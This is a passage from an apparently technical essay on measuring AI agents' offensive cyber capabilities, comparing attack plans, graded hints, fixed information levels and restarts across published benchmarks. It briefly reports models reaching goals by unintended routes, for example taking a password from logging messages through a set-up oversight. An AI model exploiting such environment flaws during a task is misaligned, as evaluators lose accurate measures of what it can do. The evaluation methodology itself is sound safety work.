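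OpenAI also used the comparison to judge risk. It concluded that gpt-5-thinking-mini didn't reach its bar for significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed considerable help with every scenario except the simplest.

By December, models could pass both original scenarios with no plan reported, as all three models listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) did. A pass requires only one success in 16 runs, which an agent with a 5% success rate would achieve 56% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of reliability. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios.

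Newer models also did better on an outside test, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which is a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI's December card reports that GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of them, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11. The April 2025 findings therefore describe models that newer ones have far surpassed. The design is still useful for scenarios that current agents fail. For example, giving GPT-5.3-Codex a plan could help show whether it failed its three remaining scenarios because it didn't find the route or because it couldn't follow it.

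### What the agent learns from a plan

An agent with an attack plan has much less to decide about which targets to attack and in what order. It also avoids many dead ends because it can skip whatever the plan leaves out. It still has to execute each step, keep track of what it controls, recover from errors and recognise when a step is done. If a step is worded as "Take control of the web server", the agent also has to find the weakness, but naming the vulnerable function in the step mostly removes that task.

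Even a plan with no technical detail gives the agent information about the target. An agent that reads "start with the build server" learns that a build server exists, that it is probably reachable, and that something useful is there. The agent can also learn from what the plan omits. The intended attack on Online Retailer never uses the Windows machine, so an agent whose plan lists only the other components can ignore that machine.

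An agent that does better with a plan may therefore be benefiting from these facts and not from better strategy. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could give the agent an unordered list of the components that matter in some runs and the same list in the right order in others. A difference between the two groups of runs would show the value of the ordering, provided the agent can't easily infer the order from the list.

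The facts in a plan help more in a larger network. An agent has few wrong places to look in a network with five components. On Liu and colleagues' ranges, where most of the machines are decoys, a plan that named the useful machines would remove most of the search. OpenAI acknowledges that its scenarios contain fewer distracting details than a real network, which makes the best path easier to find. A plan may therefore help more in a real company's network than it does on OpenAI's range.

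### Vague, wrong and ignored plans

The label "with a plan" covers very different amounts of help. OpenAI describes its plan as a rough one that identifies the relevant components and their approximate order. If the plan had also named the flaw in the web server, the step where the models got stuck would have been easier, and they might have succeeded. That success would look like evidence of better planning, even though the plan had told the models about a weakness.

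Plans can also go out of date. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token, but it used a route that OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI then closed that route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario. A plan written from the successful run would have led later agents to a weakness that no longer existed. An agent that trusted the plan could do worse than one without help, and its failure would mainly show that it failed to notice the problem and replan. The evaluator should therefore run the reference solution on the exact version of the range that the agents will face.

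Evaluators can also deliberately give an agent a wrong plan, such as one that swaps two steps or names a component that doesn't advance the attack, to measure how long the agent follows instructions that conflict with what it observes. They should report these runs separately, since averaging them with runs under a correct plan would hide both results.

A correct plan can also hurt if it steers the agent away from a better route. In a scenario called HTTPS Oracle, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to find a cryptographic flaw by watching network traffic. Instead, it recovered the password from messages sent to a logging service, which was possible because of an oversight in OpenAI's set-up. An agent with a plan for the intended route might never have looked at those messages. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model found the intended flaw.

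Some agents don't properly use the help they receive. OpenAI reports that its older models did not always read the solver code properly. Suppose a model uses the code in 40% of its runs, succeeds in 90% of those, and fails whenever it doesn't use the code. It scores 36%, the same as a model that always uses the code but succeeds in only 36% of its runs. The evaluator can tell the two apart by checking in the logs whether the agent opened the code, ran it, and changed it sensibly when the code failed.

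OpenAI's set-up may also have caused some of the older models' difficulties. Agents had to send their commands into the range through an encrypted connection, so a model that understood the plan and the code could still fail by mishandling the connection. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini did better partly because they were better at handling complex commands over this connection.

Other agents may start on a plan and then abandon it. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models on separate challenges and saw some strategic planning, but that the models sometimes mistook small setbacks for serious failures and changed strategy completely. An agent that does this might drop a correct plan after one failed command, and its score would then be weak evidence of whether it could have carried out the rest.

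### An expert's plan against the agent's own

OpenAI compared giving the agent a plan with giving it none. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) instead compared an expert's plan with one the agent writes for itself, using five models. The work comes from the same Canadian research council as that of Lohrasbi and colleagues and apparently uses the same two attack scenarios, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence.

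In one mode, the agent received an expert's fixed list of tasks, nine in the first scenario and ten in the second. In another, it wrote its own task list and success criteria. In the fully autonomous mode, it also had to investigate the network and map the machines, accounts and privileges itself. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed out of the total on the list, using the best run in each case. DeepSeek has no published results for the last four columns.

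| Model | First scenario: expert's plan | Own plan | Autonomous | Second scenario: expert's plan | Own plan | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

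Mamun and colleagues conclude that expert plans lead to higher completion rates. This is probably right, but the fraction of tasks completed is a poor measure of the difference. An agent that writes its own list decides how finely to divide the work, and it can raise its percentage by adding easy tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks in the autonomous mode but never got access to the final target. Claude Opus 4.5 missed one of the 20 tasks on its own list but reached the protected file.

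A better comparison is whether the agent reached the goal. In the first scenario, three of the five models did so with the expert's plan. Mamun and colleagues mark only one run on an agent's own plan, Opus's, as reaching the goal. In the second scenario, no model completed the expert's list.

Several other features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain:

- Reporting only the best of several runs favours a mode whose results vary widely, and Mamun and colleagues found more variation when agents planned for themselves. The average advantage of the expert's plan could be larger than the table suggests.
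- In runs with the expert's plan, a judge model also gave feedback based on the expert's success criteria, so the agent had help with more than planning.
- The researchers checked this judge's verdicts by hand only for runs with the expert's plan. Errors in its verdicts on the other runs could have raised or lowered those scores.

The expert's plan for the first scenario was also more detailed than the one OpenAI describes. Several of its steps named the tool or technique to use, so the agents needed to know less.

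Even so, execution remained difficult. In the first scenario, preparing the target machine took four attempts because of syntax and permission errors. Another task took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Mamun and colleagues conclude, much as the OpenAI results suggest, that the main difficulty is often carrying out and verifying dependent steps, not forming an abstract plan.

A plan may also help simply by reducing the number of tokens an agent uses. In the first scenario, Sonnet used about 129,000 tokens with the expert's plan and 1.25 million in the autonomous mode. Under a tight token limit, an agent with a plan could succeed because it reached the hard step with more tokens left. But in the second scenario, Sonnet used about 515,000 tokens with the plan and 205,000 without it.

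### Leaving the planning to the agent

OpenAI did not test a setup in which the agent plans and something else carries out the steps. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) came close in *Incalmo*. In their system, a language model chooses among five kinds of high-level action, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software performs it. They compared this system with the best of the existing systems they had tried, in which the model writes its own commands under a prompt that the researchers wrote with a domain expert.

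Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five runs on each of 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset in any of the five runs. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the other system on 3. Incalmo obtained a critical asset in all five runs on 28 networks, so allowing several attempts explains little of the gap.

Incalmo helps with planning as well as execution, so its results don't show that the model could already plan and only needed help with execution. One of its services suggests possible attack paths, and another records what the agent has found. In a smaller test on ten networks, Singer and colleagues removed the models' direct access to both services, and each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Incalmo also supplies knowledge of weaknesses by selecting the exploit for each target.

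The short list of actions also helps with planning, because a model that can choose only among five useful kinds of action has much less opportunity to waste effort. In the system that wrote its own commands, 47% to 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the attack.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the five high-level actions with 19 smaller ready-made ones, such as reading a file, and left the two services in place. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, whereas each had succeeded on six to nine with the high-level actions. The models didn't have to write low-level commands in either version, so this result suggests that much of Incalmo's advantage came from reducing the number of decisions the model had to make and connect correctly.

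Execution still mattered. When Singer and colleagues gave all five kinds of action to language-model agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three test networks. When they replaced only the software for moving between machines, it succeeded on all three. Mamun and colleagues object that using specialised software for this work hides how well a model recovers from syntax errors and failed commands, and that poor recovery is a major cause of failure in practice. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict what a model could do with ordinary tools, but less so if an attacker could obtain similar software.

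Most of Incalmo's remaining failures seem to come from poor planning. The three networks it never solved required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the models didn't seem to account for the two giving different results. On other networks, the model sometimes stopped after obtaining one critical asset, although it could have queried the system for further paths to explore. Across all its runs, Incalmo obtained every critical asset on only 9 of the 40 networks.

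## Releasing hints in graded steps

An attack plan gives an agent all of its help at the start, so the result shows only whether that much help was enough. A hint ladder gives hints in sequence, so the evaluator can see how much help the agent needs to succeed.

Evaluators can give an agent graded help in two ways, and people use the word "hints" for both. In a live ladder, the run starts without hints, and a person or script gives the agent the next one whenever it gets stuck. With fixed levels, each run starts with a set amount of information and nobody steps in during the run. The evaluator then compares runs that started with different amounts.

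*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024), a set of text-based escape-room games, uses both fixed hint levels and live help. Each game comes in three versions, and in the easiest one the descriptions of objects may suggest how to use them. In all three versions, an agent that goes 50 actions without making progress gets help, so that every run eventually reaches the end of the game.

Evaluators of long cyber attacks would mainly want to release hints in steps during a run because this gets the run to the late stages. Fixing the level of hints before the run doesn't guarantee that it gets that far, but makes it much easier to tell how much the information helped.

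### Graduated prompts and paid hints

In the 1980s, the psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown used graded hints to test how well children learn. When a child got stuck on a puzzle, such as continuing a series of letters, the tester gave scripted hints, starting with general ones and ending, if necessary, with the solution. The main result was the number of hints the child needed. They called the method graduated prompting, and it was appealing because two children who both fail a puzzle alone may need very different amounts of help with it.

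The same is true of two agents that both score zero. But the children kept what they learned from one puzzle to the next, whereas an agent usually starts each run with an empty memory. Its hint count therefore measures how far it was from solving one task, not how quickly it learns.

Many capture-the-flag competitions deduct points when a player takes a hint, which discourages players from asking too early and leaves them to decide when a hint is worth the lost points. An evaluator could let an agent request hints on the same terms. The score would then also depend on how well the agent judges when to ask, so for most capability tests it is simpler for the evaluator to control the timing.

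### Writing the hints

A typical ladder starts by pointing at a place, then names the weakness, then gives the step away. In this invented example, the agent controls a web server and needs a working login for a database server:

| Hint | Content | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look more closely at the files on the web server | Choose where to look |
| 2 | One of the programs there stores a password in readable form | Work out which kind of weakness to look for |
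| 3 | The name of the file, and the fact that its password opens the database server | Search the files, and connect the finding to the next step |
| 4 | The login itself | Anything before the milestone |

The fourth hint has much the same effect as a milestone restart, except that the agent keeps its history.

Each hint should remove as little work as possible. A first hint such as "look for stored passwords on the web server" gives away both the location and the weakness, so the evaluator can't tell which one helped. Hints about milestones are also safer than hints about particular commands, which may not apply if the agent has taken an unexpected route.

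A model often already knows about the kind of weakness that a hint names. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,996 questions about techniques from past competitions, once with four possible answers and once with none. GPT-4 Turbo got 86% right with the options and 52% without them. Guessing explains only a little of the gap, since a model that knew 81% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 86%. Strict marking of the open questions probably widened the gap, and the models are old by now. Still, a large part of the difficulty seems to have been recognising which known technique fitted the situation, which a hint naming the weakness makes unnecessary.

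More specific hints can also lower scores. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of agents on AI research tasks, some runs received the correct solution as a hint. Scores rose on two kinds of design task and fell on three kinds of data preparation. *InnovatorBench* attributes the drop to the agent trying to reproduce the solution exactly and not coding well enough to do so. Evaluators should therefore test the last hint by itself. If agents that have it from the start still fail, either the hint is badly written or the agents can't carry out what it describes.

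The hints on a ladder differ in how much help they give. An agent that needs two hints out of four isn't halfway to solving the task alone, and two hints on one task may give away more than four on another. Reporting which hint the agent needed at each milestone is more informative than adding them up.

### Fixed levels in AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange (Liu and colleagues, June 2026) has three fixed levels of information for each of its two tracks. In the web track, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 web applications. In the post-exploitation track, they break into eight cyber ranges through their entry points and try to take over as many machines as they can.

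| Level | Web track | Post-exploitation track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The addresses of the entry points |
| 1 | Adds the addresses within the application that have flaws | Adds a map of the subnets and the machines that connect them |
| 2 | Adds the type of each flaw | Adds specific known flaws and other weaknesses, such as where to find leaked credentials |

Liu and colleagues tested six systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen-3.7-Max and Kimi-2.6 each ran in their own developer's coding agent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code. Each system had three attempts at each level, with a limit of 150 steps in the web track and 500 in the post-exploitation track. The table gives the success rate of an average attempt, in percent:

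| Model | Web: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Post-exploitation: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
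| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Most of the improvement comes at level 1 in the web track and at level 2 in the post-exploitation track. When a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, the six systems gained an average of 12.12 points at level 1 and another 3.33 at level 2 on the web tasks. On the post-exploitation tasks, they gained an average of 0.00 points at level 1 and 13.42 at level 2.

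Liu and colleagues conclude that finding the vulnerable address is a major obstacle in the web track. GPT-5.5's results without hints also support this, since it found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the application's starting address but only 11% of those six away.

The average change of 0.00 at level 1 in the post-exploitation track is partly a coincidence. Every best-of-three score in the track is a multiple of 1/41, so one target is apparently worth about 2.4 points. At level 1, Qwen-3.7-Max gained three targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost two, Kimi-2.6 lost one, and the other three systems did not change.

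Some scores fell when the agent had more information. GPT-5.5's best-of-three result on the web tasks dropped from 52 flaws to 48 when it was also told the type of each flaw. This could easily be luck, because its runs varied a lot. At level 0, it found 14 of its 31 flaws in only one of the three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7's average on the post-exploitation track fell from 15.0% to 10.6% at level 1, which is harder to interpret. The reported cost per run halved at the same time, so many runs probably ended early. Claude Opus 4.7 also stopped 12 runs by refusing on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its scores. If it refused more often at one level than at another, the scores at those levels would cover different mixes of ranges.

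### What a level gives away

"Level 1" means different things in the two tracks. On the web tasks, the agent learns where the flaws are. On the post-exploitation tasks, it gets a map that doesn't show which machines are vulnerable, and most of the machines are decoys. It learns which ones are vulnerable, and what is wrong with each, only at level 2. Knowing where to attack may be just as valuable inside a network as on a website, but the level 1 results don't test this.

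The list of addresses in the web track also reveals how many flaws the evaluators are looking for and which ones count, although the rest of the prompt allows for any number. Agents sometimes found real flaws outside the 110, including some nobody had reported before, but these didn't raise their scores. Part of the improvement at level 1 may have come from agents spending their 150 steps on flaws that counted toward their scores.

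Liu and colleagues modelled their levels on an earlier benchmark. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent has to write an input file that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired version. There are four levels:

- At level 0, the agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, which may cover its rough location, type and cause.
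- Level 2 adds the error record from a crash that a working input caused, with function names and line numbers.
- Level 3 adds the repair and the source code of the repaired version.

Level 3 greatly narrows the search, since the median program has about 387,000 lines of code and the median repair changes seven. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the 1,507 flaws at level 0 and about 9% (141) at level 1. Wang and colleagues report much higher rates at levels 2 and 3. The model dates from April 2025, so these rates are out of date, but they illustrate a scoring problem that remains. An agent at level 0 can look for any flaw in the program but gets credit for only one. Some of the difference between 3.5% and 9% arises because the description identifies the flaw that counts.

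Unlike the steps in an arbitrary series of hints, each CyberGym level corresponds to a situation that a real attacker might be in, so the score at each level is informative on its own. At level 1, the attacker has read a public report of the flaw. At level 3, the vendor has published a patch, and the attacker is working backwards from it to reach systems that haven't installed it.

Evaluators disagree about which hint levels are realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 as the most realistic of the four and treats levels 2 and 3 as leaking parts of the solution. That is right for testing whether an agent can work from a bug report, but wrong for testing how fast an agent could turn a published patch into an attack, since every attacker would have the patch. Each level needs a sentence explaining who would have the information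 it provides and when.

### Why cumulative levels can't credit a single hint

In both benchmarks, each level includes everything from the level below. The gain at level 2 can be a very poor measure of the value of what level 2 added.

Take two facts about an attack, the location of a server and the flaw in it, and some invented success rates:

| | Flaw not given | Flaw given |
|---|---|---|
| **Location not given** | 10% | 10% |
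| **Location given** | 10% | 70% |

The agent needs to know both the location and the flaw, so the 60-point gain comes from the two hints together. But whichever hint the evaluator gives first appears to be worth nothing, and the second appears to be worth all 60 points, even though the agent and the task are the same in either order.

Facts can also substitute for one another. If either fact alone had raised success to 70%, and both together had raised it no further, the fact given first would have appeared to account for the whole gain.

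Either pattern could be present in the AgentCyberRange results. In the post-exploitation track, no agent was given the list of weaknesses without the map, so the map may be useless, or agents may have needed it to use the list. Liu and colleagues say the map alone is not enough for reliable post-exploitation, and the data support that. On the web tasks, no agent was given the types of flaw without the addresses. An agent that knew only that an application had, say, two injection flaws might also have done better than one that knew nothing.

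An evaluator has to run all four combinations of two facts to separate their effects. Each added fact doubles the number of combinations, so five facts need 32. A smaller design tests each fact alone, then all the facts with one left out at a time. With five facts, that takes 12 conditions, including one with no facts and one with all five. If a fact helps alone but removing it from the full set doesn't hurt performance, it is probably a substitute for one of the others. A fact that does nothing alone, but whose removal hurts performance a lot, is probably part of a combination.

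An evaluator who only wants to know what a whole package of information is worth can test it as a single hint. *Memphis* (2026) does this in a simulated, non-cyber task where an agent has to get lamps made. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, and the fact that phone stands worked well but were scarce. Trials with and without the hint used the same five random starting set-ups, so differences between set-ups couldn't favour either condition. Over three rounds, the hint added 8.5 lamps per trial, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 10.1. Records of the trials suggested which part of the hint had mattered most. Without the hint, the agent rejected folding stands as too expensive because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. This is weaker evidence than a separate condition would give, but it requires no extra trials, and an evaluator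 could look for similar evidence in the logs of a cyber test.

### Hints during a run

Releasing graded hints during a run removes the need for a separate set of runs at each hint level. *VisEscape* (2025), a set of escape rooms that agents explore partly by sight, gave agents guidance towards the next checkpoint when they had been stuck for 30 steps. Success rates rose for all the models, and the smaller models relied on hints more often.

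It is hard to tell how much of such an increase the hints caused, because only stuck runs get them. Suppose 100 runs reach the same milestone. Forty pass it without help. The other 60 get stuck, and each receives a hint and 50 more steps, after which 24 of them pass. The pass rate is 40% among runs that got a hint and 100% among those that didn't, so comparing the two groups makes the hints look harmful.

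Crediting the hint with all 24 passes would overstate its effect, because the stuck runs also got extra time. If 12 of the 60 would have passed with 50 more steps and no hint, the hint accounts for only the other 12 passes.

To separate the effect of a hint from the effect of the extra time that comes with it, an evaluator can give some stuck runs the extra time without the hint. The script assigns each stuck run at random to one of the two groups, and both groups get the same number of additional steps. In a cyber range, the evaluator can also copy a stuck run, including its machines and full history, and continue one copy with the hint and one without. This removes most of the chance differences between the groups, but it is still worth continuing each copy several times because the model's choices vary.

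A message can affect a run regardless of what it says. Wang and colleagues found that one of their models, o4-mini, often ended the run too early by stopping to ask the user for confirmation. In one set of 200 tasks, the agent tested by Ji and colleagues failed 182, and it gave up in 67 of those failures. Almost any reply might have got such a run moving again. The group without the hint should therefore receive a neutral message, such as "keep going", when the other group receives the hint.

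That message isn't completely neutral, because it corrects any agent that wrongly concluded it had finished. Where agents often make this mistake, a third group can get the extra steps without a message. This works only for agents that are still running, since one that has stopped needs a prompt to continue.

#### When the hint comes and who gives it

Two helpers working from the same ladder of hints can produce quite different scores. An expert may notice a run going wrong after five commands, while a less experienced helper waits for fifty. Someone who knows the target well may also state the useful part of a hint more clearly, or respond to a promising command with unscripted encouragement. Fixed wording removes most of these differences. The evaluator should write all the hints before the first run, send them exactly as written, and log the step at which each one arrives.

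Graded hints also need a rule for when to release them. Qian and colleagues count an agent as stuck after 50 consecutive actions in which it neither completes a key step nor collects a new tool. Applying this rule takes some care in a cyber range, where an agent can collect new things indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. If any new password restarted the count, an agent that kept finding useless ones would never get help. Counting from the last milestone on a known route avoids this, but it would give hints to an agent making good progress on an unforeseen route.

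Repeated actions can also trigger hints. *M-Plan* (2026) describes a planning aid for agents that uses two versions of this rule. In household and shopping tasks, the agent gets a hint whenever it repeats any earlier action. In formal planning problems, where repeating an action can be correct, it gets a hint only if it repeats the action it has just taken. In both cases, an invalid action also triggers a hint. The second rule seems a better starting point for cyber tasks, where an agent often has good reason to run the same scan again from a new machine. *M-Plan* also suspends hints when the agent would otherwise keep getting the same one. With graded hints, that would be the time to release the next one.

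When hints are released only after a stall, waiting for them uses up the agent's step budget. With a limit of 500 steps and a hint after every 50 steps without progress, a run can receive at most nine hints that it still has steps left to use. An agent that needs four hints at an early milestone will spend at least 200 steps there and have far fewer left for the later stages than an agent that needed none. Adding the same number of steps with each hint solves this, as long as runs without hints also get the extra steps.

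#### Comparing hints and agents

Each successive hint goes to a more selected group of runs. The second hint goes only to runs that the first one didn't help, and the third only to runs that neither of the first two helped. So the third hint may be followed by fewer successes than the first, even though it gives away much more. Comparing the two requires fixed levels, with separate runs that start with each hint.

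Comparing how often hints help different agents has a similar problem. A strong agent usually gets stuck later in the attack, so its hints are for harder steps. If it passes a step after 30% of the hints it receives and a weaker agent does so after 50% of its own, the weaker agent isn't necessarily better at using advice. The evaluator can compare them at the same milestone, preferably starting both from the same prepared state.

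Hints also stay in the agent's context. A hint at the second milestone that points to a password in a configuration file may lead the agent to check configuration files on every machine it reaches afterwards. Its results at the fourth milestone would then depend partly on that hint, even if it needed no further help there. So a run can count as unguided only up to its first hint.

### Live expert help in published tests

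A single search found no published cyber test in which an expert gave graded hints to a stuck agent under controlled conditions. Such tests may exist, but for now the best examples of fixed triggers for hints come from escape-room games. In AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks, a person can give the agent one subtask at a time, which is closer to subtask guidance than to graded hints. He et al. recommend moving from human-assisted to fully autonomous tests, because mixing the two makes comparisons between systems unreliable. Reporting assisted and autonomous scores separately would also address that concern.

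The closest example of scripted live hints in a cyber setting is an agent that Ji and colleagues built for capture-the-flag tasks. Its software sends a prepared message when the model calls certain tools. If the model calls a tool to get a program's low-level machine instructions, for example, the message suggests looking at a more readable version of the code first. The software also searches a database of past solutions and gives the model any that look similar to the current task. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 73 of 100 tasks with the database and 59 without it. But the search sometimes returned advice for a different situation, which misled the model. Because these hints depend on what the model does and not on whether it is stuck, they are more a part of the scaffold than of an evaluator's graded series of hints.

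The study by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind that introduced the milestone method also measured live expert help, though on self-proliferation tasks rather than attacks on networks. At a given step, the model proposes several possible next actions and a human expert picks the one most likely to lead to success. Because the expert adds no explanation, this help is easier to measure than a written hint. Picking one of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits, so an agent that needs an expert to pick from ten options at three different steps receives at most about ten bits of help.

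Evaluators can use the same figures to estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, even when that rate is far too low to observe directly. If only one of the ten options works at each of the three steps, an agent choosing at random gets all three right once in 1,000 runs on average.

This method is weak because it assumes that only one option works at each step. If five of the ten options would have led to success at each step, the agent would get through all three steps once in eight runs, not once in 1,000. The expert's choice shows only that one of the ten options was good. Højmark and colleagues tested this method alongside the milestone method. This method underestimated the true success rate on every task, and by more than the milestone method did. They trace the error to the factor that converts the expert's choices into a probability.

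## Why a score under one kind of guidance cannot stand in for another

Subtask questions, restarts, plans and hints can each turn a failed run into a successful one, but they take different work away from the agent. The table below compares them across the seven parts of a task. The restart column covers only the stages after the restart point, since a restart removes the earlier ones. The hint column uses the invented ladder of four hints, which in order point to a place, name the kind of weakness, identify the file and give the login.

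| | Subtask questions | Milestone restart | Attack plan | Hint ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Partly removed | Partly removed | Removed | Removed by hint 1 |
| Ordering the steps | Removed | Partly removed | Removed | Partly removed by hint 3 |
| Knowing the weakness | Partly removed | Left in | Left in, unless the plan names it | Removed by hint 2 |
| Executing | Left in | Left in | Left in | Left in until hint 4 |
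| Keeping track of state | Partly removed | Partly removed | Left in | Left in |
| Recovering from errors | Partly removed | Left in | Left in | Partly removed |
| Recognising when a step is done | Partly removed | Left in | Left in | Left in |
| **Confounds controlled** | Early failures that end the run | Budget and context at the start of the stage | Differences in the route chosen | Runs that stop before the late stages |
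| **Confounds added** | Turns divided differently; later questions that give away earlier answers | A cleaner state; lost memory | Facts about the target; shorter runs | Timing of hints; extra steps; help only for stuck runs |

Subtask questions help an agent recover because the test continues after a wrong answer, and the next question may contain the answer the agent missed. Zhang and colleagues show this in a run of GPT-4o on the MOTP task. The model failed to name the file whose flaw lets an attacker bypass the one-time password. The next question named that file and asked about a detail in it. GPT-4o answered that question and the remaining ones correctly, and found the flag. *CT0* (2026), which describes a small language model specialised for security, uses a version of the same test that reveals the correct answer after every question, so a wrong answer hinders the agent even less.

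A restart partly removes the need for ordering because the evaluator has already decided where each stage begins. The agent never has to work out which stage comes next, though it still orders the steps within a stage. Live hints help with recovery because they arrive only after a stall, so a hint also signals that the agent's current approach isn't working. The confounds in the hint column apply to live hints. Fixed levels avoid the timing and selection problems, but more runs stop early.

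### The question each form answers

A subtask question tests whether the agent can do a step when pointed to it. A restart tests whether it can do a stage from a clean start, and giving it a plan tests whether it can carry that plan out. A hint ladder measures how much the agent must be told before it succeeds, so its result is an amount of help rather than a success rate.

A good result under one kind of guidance doesn't imply a good result under another. An agent might pass every stage from a restart and still fail to carry out a plan. Another might follow a plan well but fail from a restart because nobody has told it where to go next. An agent might also identify every flawed file in MOTP but be unable to write the exploit.

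In Cybench, models that answered more of the subtask questions did not always finish more tasks. Of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview did best on the subtask questions, answering an average of 46.8% per task, but it found the flag on only 10% of tasks in the same runs. GPT-4o answered 28.7% of the questions and found the flag on 17.5% of tasks.

Even two scores with the same label may measure different things. Happe and Cito found no shared meaning of "subtask" in the papers they reviewed. Some researchers matched the agent's logs to a public catalogue of attack techniques after the run, while others wrote a list of required steps beforehand. An agent that took an unusual route could score well against the catalogue but poorly against the list.

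### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the agent does four things: it finds the relevant machines and weaknesses, plans the order of attack, executes the steps, and persists through setbacks. Two invented agents have these success rates:

| | Finding | Planning | Executing | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

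If the four are independent, the agent's overall success rate is their product. When the evaluator supplies one of them, its rate becomes 1 and drops out of the product:

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Planning supplied | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Execution supplied | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Without guidance, agent B succeeds almost twice as often as agent A, but when both are given a plan, A succeeds more than twice as often as B because A is good at everything except planning. An evaluator who tested both agents only with a plan would wrongly rank A above B for unguided attacks.

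Adjusting the guided scores by a fixed factor doesn't solve this. B's unguided score is 90% of its score with a plan. An evaluator who applied that ratio to A would predict an unguided score of 0.58, more than four times the true figure. A's score of 0.65 with a plan is compatible with any unguided score from 0 to 0.65, depending on how well A plans.

Under these assumptions, an evaluator could recover the unguided score by supplying each of the four parts in turn. Each guided score leaves out one factor, so each factor appears in three scores, and the product of all four scores is the cube of the unguided rate. For A, the scores are 0.144, 0.648, 0.144 and 0.162. Their product is about 0.0022, and its cube root gives an unguided rate of about 0.13. This method could help when unguided success is too rare to observe, but it needs four separate tests and depends heavily on the model being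 right.

### Where real agents depart from the model

The model assumes the four rates are independent. A hidden common cause would make the true success rate higher than their product, as with the stage rates from restarts.

It also assumes that supplying one part leaves the others unchanged. A plan that names the relevant machines helps with finding as well as planning. If it raised both rates to 1, A would score 0.72 and B 0.45. The ranking with a plan would be the same as before, but B would appear to benefit a good deal from help with planning, even though most of its gain came from the facts in the plan.

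Supplying a part may also leave its rate far below 1, because some agents can't use what they are given. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could gain administrator rights on Linux machines with and without guidance. GPT-4o rose from 42% to 67% with guidance. Llama 3.1 8B solved only one more case, and Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 8%, which the paper attributes to missing knowledge of penetration testing. With both guidance and improved agent software, these two small models also reached 67%. Guidance alone didn't help Qwen, but it may have become useful once the software supplied what the model lacked.

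The assumption that every attack needs all four abilities is also too strict. An agent that plans badly can still succeed by attacking every machine it finds, if it has enough steps. Its effective planning rate then depends on how many steps it is allowed and how many decoys the network contains.

An agent's rates also vary between tasks. Deng and colleagues added better tools to an agent running GPT-5.2, and its score on a set of web security tasks rose from 54 to 68. On GOAD, a practice network of Windows servers, the agent compromised two machines with or without the better tools. It compromised a third after the researchers added a component that helps it plan its search. These were changes to the scaffold, not guidance from an evaluator, but the results suggest that a gain from help with execution on one kind of task can't be carried over to another.

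All of this changes the numbers in the example, sometimes by a lot, but it does not give an evaluator a reliable way to convert a score under one form of guidance into a score under another.

### Evidence from published comparisons

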